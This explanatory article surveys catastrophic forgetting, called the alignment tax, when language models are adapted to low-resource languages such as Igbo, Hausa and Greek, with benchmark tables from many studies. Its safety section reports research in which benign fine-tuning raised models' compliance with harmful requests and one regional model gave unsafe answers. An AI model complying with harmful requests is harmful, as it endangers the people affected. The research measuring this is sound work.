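# The alignment tax in adapting language models to low-resource languages

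## What is the alignment tax when a model learns a new language?

Most language models learned mainly from English or Chinese text. Developers can teach such a model another language by training it further on text in that language. The model usually improves in the new language but gets worse at things it could do before, such as following English instructions or writing working code. Some researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Most call it catastrophic forgetting, an older term for the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data without the old.

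### How developers train a language model

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers (an "8B" model has eight billion). Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit real text. For each token in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average, then repeats with the next batch.

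Pretraining runs this procedure over a vast collection of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it generated more writing assignments instead.

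Developers train a base model further to turn it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model requests paired with good answers, and it learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

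Developers mostly add a language through continual pretraining, which continues next-token prediction on raw text in the target language, the one the model is learning. They often have no better option. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* that instruction data in such languages is often missing or too expensive to write, and that machine-translated data does not work consistently.

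Full fine-tuning can change every weight during this extra training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little usable text for training, however many people speak it. Yamaguchi and colleagues list the shares of several languages in a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive supplied over 95% of the pretraining text for the model they worked with. English makes up 43.8% of the snapshot, Nepali 0.05%, Kyrgyz 0.01%, Amharic and Hausa 0.003% each, and Igbo 0.0007%. English is about 840 times as common as Nepali and roughly 60,000 times as common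 as Igbo.

Even a widely spoken language can have little written text. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but in formal settings they write a standard Chinese modeled on Mandarin, and many have long regarded written Cantonese as vulgar. It therefore appears mostly in social media and private messages. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched thirteen years of Common Crawl snapshots, found 477,298 distinct Cantonese documents, and kept 31,505 after scoring them for quality.

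The tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is a further handicap. It was fixed before the model was trained on the new language, and it often splits text in that language into many tiny pieces. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic model, describes earlier adaptation projects that enlarged the token vocabulary for this reason.

### Why developers still adapt models

Cheng and colleagues themselves ask why anyone should train a special model for Cantonese when the largest models now handle a great many languages. Models with over a trillion parameters (weights) score close to the maximum on many tests made for particular languages and countries, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cover many languages by default.

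They answer that raw capability is no longer the main motive. Businesses and governments have documents to process and archives to search, and some need to do this on their own machines, which in practice limits the model to roughly 100 billion parameters. Others also want the weights, the training data and the running of the model under national or regional control. Models built this way are called sovereign models. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026), a project on Thai, defines the sovereign setting as one where developers must keep control over weights, data and training methods, usually with little computing power and few experts.

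Cost is one reason to adapt an open model instead of renting a commercial one or training a new one. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of commercial models among the obstacles to local use, along with governance and sovereignty. Wolof has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. The researchers, who work at the telephone company Orange, adapted open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which Orange is now trying out in customer care. Training a model from scratch would cost far more than renting one. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes adding Welsh to an open model, notes that the Llama 3.1 family took 39.3 million hours of computation on H100 chips. That would take ten thousand chips more than five months.

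The argument from control has limits. *Thomson* (2026) calls sovereignty a spectrum and concedes that adapting an open model does not reduce a country's dependence on AI chip makers. A user who only wants good answers in Cantonese and does not mind where the computation happens may have no reason to prefer an adapted model.

Losing old abilities is a serious problem for those who need an adapted model. A customer-care model that has learned Wolof, for example, must still follow the company's instructions. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai report that adapted base models often have strong regional knowledge but lag behind leading models at following instructions and using software tools, and that few organizations adopt them as a result.

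### Where the phrase comes from

The term "alignment tax" originally had nothing to do with languages. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap in competence between an AI system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the best system one could have without that requirement.

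Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic then measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They used a light method, either putting fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before the user's text or training the model to behave as if those conversations were there. On two tests of Python programming, the sample conversations made small models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On a test of predicting words in a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier methods might reduce performance more.

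Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 by reinforcement learning on human ratings, and its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text made the drops smaller on every test. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test but still scored below it on translation and two reading tests. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the earlier model worked less well. The researchers were concerned that if aligned models perform worse, customers have a reason to choose unaligned ones.

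Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, later distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. They are lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. Only lost performance matters here. Leike defines a performance tax on an ability as a drop in the model's score on that ability after alignment. Sometimes the score rises instead, which makes the tax negative.

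Researchers are still measuring the tax in this sense, and its size depends heavily on the task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training on pairs of better and worse answers had no detectable effect on extracting information, but it lowered scores by about 3.5 points on a task in the JSON data format and by 30 points on a routing task.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, apply the term "alignment tax" to learning a new language. They define the tax as gains in a low-resource language "achieved at the expense of general competence". They trained a model on Tibetan tasks and measured the tax with a reading test in Chinese, the source language, in which the model was already strong. They justify borrowing the term by describing language expansion as an alignment problem in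 which good examples are scarce.

This second use of the term concerns adapting a model to a language, not to human values. Ouyang and colleagues described losses caused by training a model to behave well, whereas a model that learns Tibetan or Igbo may lose good behavior itself, such as refusing harmful requests, among other things.

Most papers on language adaptation use only the term "catastrophic forgetting", so that term is necessary for searching the literature. Yamaguchi and colleagues use it, as do Liu and Niehues (2025) in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, where "alignment" instead refers to methods that bring a model's internal representations of different languages closer together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, in which training has overwritten an ability, from an alignment tax, in which the ability survives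 but has become harder to trigger. Under that distinction, continual pretraining causes forgetting, so most of the loss that comes with a new language would not count as an alignment tax. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because it is impossible to tell from a lower test score alone whether an ability is gone or only harder to trigger.

### Two numbers for one trade-off

Papers on the original alignment tax usually write it as a subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate figure for what the training gained, measured against the same reference model. Language adaptation calls for the same pair, and Yamaguchi and colleagues express both as relative changes against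 the starting model, the model as it was before any adaptation:

relative change = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

One of the two numbers comes from tests in the source language and the other from tests in the target language. If the source-language number is negative, it is the alignment tax.

In a small example, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a 7B instruct model separately to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using several methods. The table gives averages over the five languages for full fine-tuning and for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. The source-language test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows precise instructions in English. The target-language test, Belebele, asks multiple-choice questions about short passages.

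| | English instructions obeyed | Relative change | Target-language questions answered correctly | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5% | | 33.4% | |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.6% | −32% | 39.3% | +18% |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9% | −1% | 31.8% | −5% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the English instruction-following score from 67.5 by 21.9 points, or about 32%, while improving reading in the new languages by 18%. It would look like a success if only the new languages were tested. AdaLoRA would look best on English alone because it lost almost nothing there, but it also learned almost nothing. On translation from English into the new languages, full fine-tuning raised the score from 20.1 to 30.7, while AdaLoRA left it at 19.9.

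The easiest way to keep every old ability is to leave the model alone, which scores zero on both counts. A low tax is therefore worth something only next to a real gain. It is tempting to merge the two numbers into one grade, but that requires a decision about how much English a point of Igbo is worth, and a translation service and a bilingual help desk would decide it differently. (The poor showing of AdaLoRA is also a result for one configuration. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not search exhaustively for each method's best settings.)

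Relative changes look large when the starting score is small, as it usually is in a low-resource language. AdaLoRA's 5% loss in reading is a drop of 1.6 points on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, so it may well mean no change. The 32% loss in English starts from a high score, so it is clearly a real decline.

Each number is also a net result of gains and losses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses "alignment tax" in a related sense, for the grammatical ability that base models lose when developers turn them into instruct models, and tracks individual test items through that training. Models failed some items they had solved before and solved others they had failed, and the overall score reflected only the difference. They failed 8.0% of the items the base model had solved in the languages with the most text,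 and 25.4% in those with the least.

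## How large is the loss, and which abilities suffer most?

Researchers judge every remedy against a baseline of full fine-tuning on raw text, with nothing done to protect the old abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this baseline on OLMo 2 Instruct 7B and 13B, which they chose partly because the developers have fully documented the training data.

Each copy of the model was trained on 200 million tokens in one of the five languages (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo), sampled from MADLAD-400, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages. Training a 7B copy took about ten hours of computing. The text contained none of the markers that separate user turns from model turns in a conversation.

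### Scores before and after

The table gives averages over the five languages. Scores run from 0 to 100, except on MT-Bench, where they run from 1 to 5. The translation and summary scores measure how much the model's wording overlaps with that of a reference text, down to short strings of characters.

| Test | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval: share of open-ended answers that an AI judge prefers to those of an older GPT-4 | 32.6 → 10.4 (−68%) | 37.2 → 14.5 (−61%) |
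| HumanEval: short programs that work at the first attempt | 44.5 → 22.2 (−50%) | 52.4 → 30.3 (−42%) |
| IFEval: precise English instructions obeyed | 67.5 → 45.6 (−32%) | 76.3 → 44.8 (−41%) |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words | 79.6 → 60.8 (−24%) | 85.3 → 74.0 (−13%) |
| MT-Bench: an AI judge's grade for two-turn conversations | 3.98 → 3.48 (−13%) | 4.06 → 3.52 (−13%) |
| XL-Sum: summaries of English news | 22.8 → 20.8 (−9%) | 24.5 → 15.7 (−36%) |
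| Tülu 3 suite: average over several safety tests | 85.1 → 79.7 (−6%) | 82.1 → 73.7 (−10%) |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 61.8 → 58.0 (−6%) | 66.5 → 64.7 (−3%) |
| Belebele: multiple-choice questions on English passages | 88.0 → 84.2 (−4%) | 89.7 → 89.2 (−1%) |
| Translation from the target language into English | 30.0 → 42.8 (+43%) | 33.3 → 40.1 (+20%) |
| Translation from English into the target language | 20.1 → 30.7 (+53%) | 22.4 → 33.6 (+50%) |
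| Belebele in the target language | 33.4 → 39.3 (+18%) | 37.4 → 49.2 (+32%) |
| MMLU in the target language | 30.4 → 32.5 (+7%) | 32.9 → 36.1 (+10%) |

Yamaguchi and colleagues report an average loss of 20.3% for the 7B model and 22.3% for the 13B model. These averages cover the eight tests that use only English, so they exclude coding and translation. The larger model did no better overall, keeping more of its mathematical ability but losing more in instruction following, safety and summarizing.

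The losses are small on tasks where the model only has to pick one of four answers and much larger where it has to write something. The clearest example is the 13B model, which still answered questions about an English passage almost as well as before, but its English summaries scored over a third lower. A developer who published only MMLU results would report a loss of 6% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger one, even though the models had lost half and two-fifths of their coding ability, respectively.

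Some of this contrast comes from how the tests are scored. Adjusted for guessing, the 7B model's loss on MMLU was about 10%, not 6%. AlpacaEval probably overstates the loss, because it counts wins against a fixed opponent, and a moderate decline in quality can turn many narrow wins into defeats. On MT-Bench, which also tests open-ended conversation but uses a judge that gives grades, the loss was only 13%. The 68% loss on AlpacaEval therefore doesn't mean that the model lost two-thirds of its conversational ability. IFEval and HumanEval don't have this problem, because a program checks whether each answer meets the instruction or passes the tests. Scores on both fell far more than on MMLU.

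Translation into English improved even though the model's English was getting worse. The starting model presumably struggled with this task mainly because it understood Nepali or Igbo poorly, and training improved that understanding. Such tests therefore belong with the gains, and counting them as tests of English ability would hide part of the tax.

The gains were uneven. Translation improved a great deal, but after training, the 7B model still got six in ten reading questions in the new languages wrong.

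The adapted model also became worse at following instructions written in the target languages. Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote translation requests in the target language and used a program to check that each answer stayed in the right language, had as many sentences as the reference, and ended with a suitable full stop. On requests to translate from English, the 7B model's pass rate fell from 76.9% to 2.2% in Hausa and from 79.8% to 39.8% in Igbo, while its translation scores in both languages rose sharply. Some of these failures may be formatting errors rather than lost ability, but either would break a program that relies on the output.

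### The damage differs between languages

The 7B model scored 14.3 on AlpacaEval after training on Nepali but 5.2 after training on Igbo. Coding scores varied even more. The 13B model solved 52.4% of the programming problems before adaptation, about 45% after training on Nepali or Amharic, and only 15.2% after training on Hausa or Igbo.

Data scarcity alone cannot explain this, since Amharic and Hausa have the same share of Common Crawl. Of the five languages, only Hausa and Igbo use the Latin alphabet, as English and program code do, so training on them may disturb more of what the model uses for English and code. Five languages are too few to establish this, and the 7B model's safety scores do not fit the explanation, since they fell furthest after training on Nepali (to 77.0) and least after training on Igbo (to 81.6).

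### Answers in two languages at once

One visible symptom is code-mixing, the unintended blending of two languages in one answer. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English to ask a model trained on Igbo how to look after a wooden table, its answer began, "To take care nke a wood table, clean ya na a soft duster". The nouns and verbs are still in English, but some of the small words that join them are in Igbo.

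That model was trained with a milder method than full fine-tuning, one that keeps about half of the weights fixed. A language-identification program flagged 6.4% of the AlpacaEval answers from 7B models trained this way as mixed-language or not in English. The figure was 16.9% for a second method, which at each update changes only the weights that matter most for the new text. Yamaguchi and colleagues give no rate for full fine-tuning, but it damaged chat ability more than either method did, so its rate is probably at least as high.

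Code-mixing accounts for only part of the lost chat ability, and many answers that stayed in English must have become worse too. The second method lowered the AlpacaEval score from 32.6 to 12.5. Even if all the flagged answers (16.9%) would otherwise have beaten GPT-4, losing to it on every one would have lowered the score only to 15.7. The milder method lowered the score to 17.6, while the same calculation for its flagged answers gives 26.2.

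### Most of the chat loss comes early

Two hundred million tokens is a lot of text for a language like Igbo, so Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Igbo training of the 7B model with 20 million tokens. The last column shows how much of the change at 200 million tokens had already appeared at 20 million.

| | Start | 20 million tokens | 200 million tokens | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
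| AlpacaEval | 32.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 68.5 | about 60 | 57% |
| Safety | 85.1 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 46% |
| IFEval | 67.5 | 64.5 | 36.9 | 10% |
| Translation into Igbo | 23.0 | 30.9 | 36.7 | 58% |
| Reading in Igbo | 30.1 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 42% |

By 20 million tokens, over half of the loss in chat and mathematics had occurred, as had over half of the gain in translation. Stopping early would therefore have done little to reduce the loss in those abilities per point of translation gained. Instruction following, however, was still nearly intact at that stage, so a team that measured only IFEval during a short training run would conclude that there was almost no alignment tax.

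### Other models, newer and older

The size of the loss also depends on the starting model. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the full Igbo training on OLMo 3, a 7B instruct model released in November 2025, and the average loss on the English tests was only 5.9%. AlpacaEval fell from 29.7 to 28.0, whereas OLMo 2 had dropped to 5.2 on the same language. IFEval fell from 79.7 to 71.7, and mathematics fell most, from 85.3 to 66.6. The gain in Igbo was still large, with the score for translation into the language rising from 24.6 to 34.4.

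This result comes from one language and one model, but it rules out any fixed ranking of abilities by fragility. MMLU was again a poor guide to the worst losses, falling by 3% while mathematics fell by 22%.

Researchers had seen the problem before instruct models became common. *BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) added eight languages to BLOOM, an open model originally trained on 46. The study used versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion weights and trained them on about 204 million tokens per language. After this continual pretraining, models of every size tested did worse than before on English sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

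Yong and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to carry out tasks from written prompts. They froze the weights of its smallest version and trained small added layers on raw German text. Its typical accuracy on the German sentence-pair test then fell from about 38.5% to 33%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained the added layers on plain BLOOM and moved them into BLOOMZ, the model kept its ability to do the task. The loss therefore came from training the instruction-following model on raw text, not from German itself. Because the starting score was barely above chance, the experiment is weak evidence of how much a stronger model would lose.

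Adapting a model with too little data could make it worse even in the language it is learning. With fewer than 100,000 text samples, a 3B version of BLOOM did worse than the unadapted model on some target-language tests, including the Russian sentence-pair test.

The outcome also varies among released national models. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compares Llama 3 8B with two models derived from it, using questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The Nordic model, from AI Sweden, scored lower than Llama 3 on the American questions (83% against 97%) and the Chinese ones (30% against 46%), and no better on the Norwegian ones (61% against 62%). Typhoon, the Thai model, stayed within about four points of Llama 3 on every set but did not improve on the Thai questions. The developers also gave these models their own instruction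 training, so the differences cannot be attributed to the new language alone.

### Safety behavior

In the OLMo 2 experiments, safety scores fell by 6% for the 7B model and 10% for the 13B model. The losses look larger when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which grew by over a third in the 7B model, from 14.9 to 20.3 points, and by almost half in the 13B model, from 17.9 to 26.3 points. These tests were in English, so they do not show how the models respond to harmful requests in Hausa or Nepali.

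*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, did test in the target languages, and most scores rose. The researchers adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil, training only the layers nearest the input and output. Both models improved on translated tests of toxic and hateful language, although Llama's truthfulness score fell by 14 points. The toxicity tests measure whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to harmful ones, so a better grasp of the language could raise the score without making the model more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

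Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless requests and answers with the help of an AI model, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them from English into eight languages, including Hindi, Irish, Portuguese and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to train six small instruct models (0.6B to 4B parameters) on one language at a time. Afterwards, they gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the training language, and counted how often it complied.

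Gemma 3 1B changed most. Before training, it complied with 30.2% of the harmful English requests. Training on the Portuguese examples raised this to 72.0%, and training on the Hindi ones raised it to 76.8%. The Portuguese training also raised compliance with harmful Portuguese requests from 17.7% to 60.3%. The model answered harmless requests about as often as before, so it had not become more compliant in general.

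Most of that rise also occurred with English training data. Gemma 3 1B reached 65.5% after training on the English originals, and the Portuguese and Hindi versions gave results only 6.5 and 11.3 points higher. The choice of language mattered more in Llama 3.2 1B, where compliance rose from 34.5% to 38.4% after English training and to 50.5% after Hindi.

Other models moved the opposite way. Qwen3 0.6B's compliance with harmful English requests fell from 83.2% to 36.5% after training on Hindi. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so it probably had not become safer, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. Gemma 3 4B became somewhat more cautious in English after training on most of the other languages. After training on Portuguese, however, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, an increase that testing only in English would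 not have revealed.

Changes in general ability did not predict any of these shifts. On a short version of MMLU, some models that had become less safe scored higher than before and others scored lower.

The experiment differs from adding a low-resource language because the models' makers already advertised support for all nine languages and the training used requests and answers instead of raw text. The experiment does show how little training can undo refusals. Hawkins and colleagues used an aggressive LoRA setting, but even with a gentler one, Gemma 3 1B complied with 36.8% to 44.8% of the harmful English requests.

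There is less evidence on models built for low-resource languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which introducing new languages during fine-tuning disrupted safety behavior that a model had already learned. *IndoSafety* (2025) tested models in Indonesian and related local languages. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asia, was the least safe model tested and gave unsafe answers to over half of the requests involving misinformation, compared with 20 to 40% for the others. The comparison does not include the model that Sailor2's developers started from, so it cannot show whether adaptation caused the weakness. Further training on Indonesian safety examples reduced Sailor2's unsafe answers in every risk category while preserving its performance on other tasks.

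## How much of the measured loss is real forgetting?

A model's test score can fall even when the model has not lost an ability. Two training runs that differ only by chance can end in different scores. A model may also know the answer but write it in a form the scoring program cannot read, or in a language the user did not ask for. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report all three problems from training models to reason in Greek. They conclude that the models forgot almost nothing. Their data support much of that conclusion, but some losses remain after every correction.

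### The Greek experiments

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who wanted models to reason in the user's language, gave 5,156 Greek questions to one model from Alibaba and one from OpenAI. Neither model wrote a single trace that was at least 90% Greek. Most traces were English with Greek mixed in, so a Greek user could not easily check the reasoning.

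The four starting models were Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron. All four are sparse. Many of their layers contain a large set of small subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The models have 21 to 36 billion weights but use only about 4 billion for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run them.

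The training corpus had 118,092 examples, of which 59,107 contained a reasoning trace. For most of these, the researchers translated a question from a public English dataset into Greek and had a commercial model solve it in Greek, keeping the trace only if its final answer was correct. The rest were ordinary requests and answers without traces. About 9% of this second group was in English, included as replay data to limit forgetting. The researchers applied LoRA with rank 32 to every third expert layer and trained for one pass through the data, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0002.

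### One recipe, three random seeds

At first, the training did not improve accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed the corpus and built five more, but none helped. They then retrained one Qwen model with a different random seed, the number that sets LoRA's initial values and the order of the examples. These runs used only the examples with traces. Before this training, the model scored 77.2 on a test of 1,000 Greek questions.

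| Seed | Score | Logic questions only | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Two teams using this recipe could have reported losses of 0.8 and 8.5 points. That 7.7-point spread was larger than any difference the researchers had seen between single runs with different corpora or recipes. The usual error bar, about ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, would not have shown this spread because it covers only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs.

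A standard formula gives the number of runs each recipe needs before a comparison between two recipes is reliable:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the largest difference between two recipes was 6.3 points. This gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 ÷ 6.3)² ≈ 10.2, or 11 runs per recipe. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take 40 runs per recipe, and the researchers did not have the resources for either number.

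Three runs are also too few to estimate σ precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points, and with those two values the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs. The 7.7-point spread is therefore a reason for caution about single runs, but it does not provide a margin of error for other models.

Safety scores also vary between seeds, including in models that are not sparse. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a 1B Llama model produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the original, so chance affected the size of the loss but cannot fully explain it.

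The same is probably true of OLMo 2 7B's largest losses under full fine-tuning. These losses are about 22 points each, averaged over five separately trained models, which is far more than differences in random seed are likely to cause. Smaller differences between individual models, such as the gap in safety between the Nepali and Igbo versions, are less certain.

A bad seed does produce a worse model, and anyone who deployed the model from seed 43 would be using one that scored 68.7. But it would be a mistake to attribute the drop to the Greek data, because the same data did not cause it in the other two runs.

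### Right answers in the wrong form

Each question in the Greek test came with an instruction to end the response with a line stating the answer. The scoring program read that line first and searched the rest of the response only if the line was missing. The released Qwen model omitted the line in 24% of its responses. The table compares that model with its starting model, first on all responses and then only on those with the line.

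| | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, all answers | 92.9 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Greek model, all answers | 83.3 | 75.8 | 37.3 |
| **Difference** | −9.6 | −6.6 | −5.3 |
| Starting model, answers with the line | 96.0 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| Greek model, answers with the line | 95.8 | 78.8 | 39.5 |
| **Difference** | −0.2 | −4.0 | −3.2 |

The loss in mathematics disappears almost completely, but more than half of the loss in commonsense and logic remains. Even this comparison may overstate the Greek model's performance. It excludes 18% of that model's mathematics answers and 46% of its logic answers, and if the model tends to omit the final line on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier.

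The researchers had already misread their commonsense results once. All twelve Greek models had shown a deficit, of 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting. Differences between random seeds would rarely lower all twelve scores, but a flaw in the test could. The researchers asked 300 of the questions again and told the models to reply with only a letter. The deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim that the models had forgotten anything.

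That reversal shows that the models still had the knowledge when they answered directly, but not that they could still use it while reasoning at length, which was the purpose of the training. A gain of 1.7 points on 300 questions is also too small to distinguish from zero. The letter-only format is itself a problem, since it lowered the starting model's logic score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

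The format explanation fits the gpt-oss model less well. After training, the model omitted the final line in 83.5% of commonsense answers, and its score fell from 63.2 to 53.7. When the researchers retrained it with added examples that ended correctly (2% of the mix), the share of missing lines fell to 25.7%, but the score was still only 53.3. The scoring program could presumably already extract most of those answers without the final line, so something else must account for the loss.

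Some tests score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a missing final line cannot lower its score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used fourteen such tests, nine in Greek and five in English, and the averages barely changed. In English, the four released models scored on average between 2.0 points below and 1.0 point above their starting models.

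All four models scored lower in English on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge: Qwen by 1.3 points, gpt-oss by 5.0, and the two Nemotrons by 6.1 and 9.4. The averages hide these losses because gains on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, largely cancelled them out. The 9.4-point drop is hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary that "nothing was forgotten", although each figure comes from a single training run.

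### The language lock

The first Greek models had learned to reason in Greek too thoroughly. When the researchers gave the Qwen version 1,000 Greek questions and told it to reason in English, it never did, although the starting model had done so every time. The researchers call this a language lock.

The model still reasoned in English on 99.3% of questions written in English, so what looks like a complete loss of English reasoning is a failure to use it on request. The researchers attribute this failure to training data in which every reasoning trace was in Greek. They built a new corpus that pairs each Greek problem and trace with the English original and its trace, so that the model would learn to reason in the language of the question.

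The retrained Qwen model followed the instruction to reason in English on 44.8% of Greek questions and mixed the languages in another 30.4% of its traces. Both Nemotron models trained on matched pairs followed it 0% of the time. The gpt-oss model followed it on 62.5% of questions, which the researchers count as a second success, but an earlier version trained without matched pairs had followed it on 95%. Matched pairs therefore partly restored Qwen's ability to reason in English when instructed, but may have made gpt-oss less likely to do so.

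The training also let users get Greek traces, which the original Qwen model never produced, even when told to. When instructed, the four released models produced them on 84 to 93% of English questions.

Comparing scores across languages can also create an apparent loss if the test questions differ in difficulty. An early Greek model scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English, but the English questions were easier. With the questions and the answer language held fixed, changing only the language of its reasoning trace moved the score by 1.4 points, which is indistinguishable from chance.

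*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) provides similar evidence at the level of single tokens, from the points where Qwen3-8B switches to the wrong language partway through an answer. The wrong-language token was the model's first choice 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among its top three 99% of the time. Blocking the unwanted language would therefore usually leave a usable alternative. The rest of the answer might still be worse, and Qwen3-8B had not been adapted to a low-resource language.

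### What reinforcement learning repaired

The Greek models had copied the reasoning in their training examples better than the final line. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore gave the Qwen model a round of reinforcement learning on 2,000 Greek and English prompts, with eight answers per prompt. A program rewarded answers that were correct, ended with the requested line and stayed within the length limit.

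The share of answers without the line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and the share in which the final answer leaked into the reasoning trace fell from 3.5% to zero. A control model went through the same training with random rewards, but its figures hardly moved (22.1% and 3.6%), so the improvement came from the rewards, not from extra training. The model still reasoned in Greek in 98.2% of traces. Another version, with an added reward for obeying explicit language instructions, reasoned in English on request 53.9% of the time, compared with 44.8%. This was below the 60% minimum the researchers had set beforehand for calling the skill trainable.

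This experiment gives another estimate of how much of the loss came from answer format. On the full Greek test, the starting model scored 80.6 and the Greek model 73.7. After reinforcement learning, the Greek model gave almost every answer in the requested format and scored 77.2, closing about half of the gap. The reward for correct answers may have contributed to this gain, and both the gain and the remaining 3.4 points are small enough to be variation between seeds.

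The study has other limits. A company is assessing models that it released, and the Greek news site Proto Thema (2026) identifies Petrocheilos as its chief executive. However, the researchers published the results they had to withdraw and set the criteria for the reinforcement-learning experiment before running it. They ran three seeds for only one configuration. All the models are sparse and all the training used LoRA, which usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Greek also has far more text than Igbo or Wolof.

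All four released models scored below their starting models in mathematics, commonsense and logic before any correction for format. These twelve comparisons come from only four training runs.

### A study that blames forgetting

In *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared five ways of adapting a model to a new language, testing three base models (Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2) on seven kinds of task in Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai.

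Two of the five methods involve no training, and these did better in nearly every case. The first, few-shot prompting, puts worked examples in the prompt, usually just one in this study. The second uses a translation model to translate the prompt into English and the answer back into the original language. The other three methods train the model through continual pretraining on 25 million tokens, the same pretraining with a new tokenizer, or supervised fine-tuning on machine-translated instructions.

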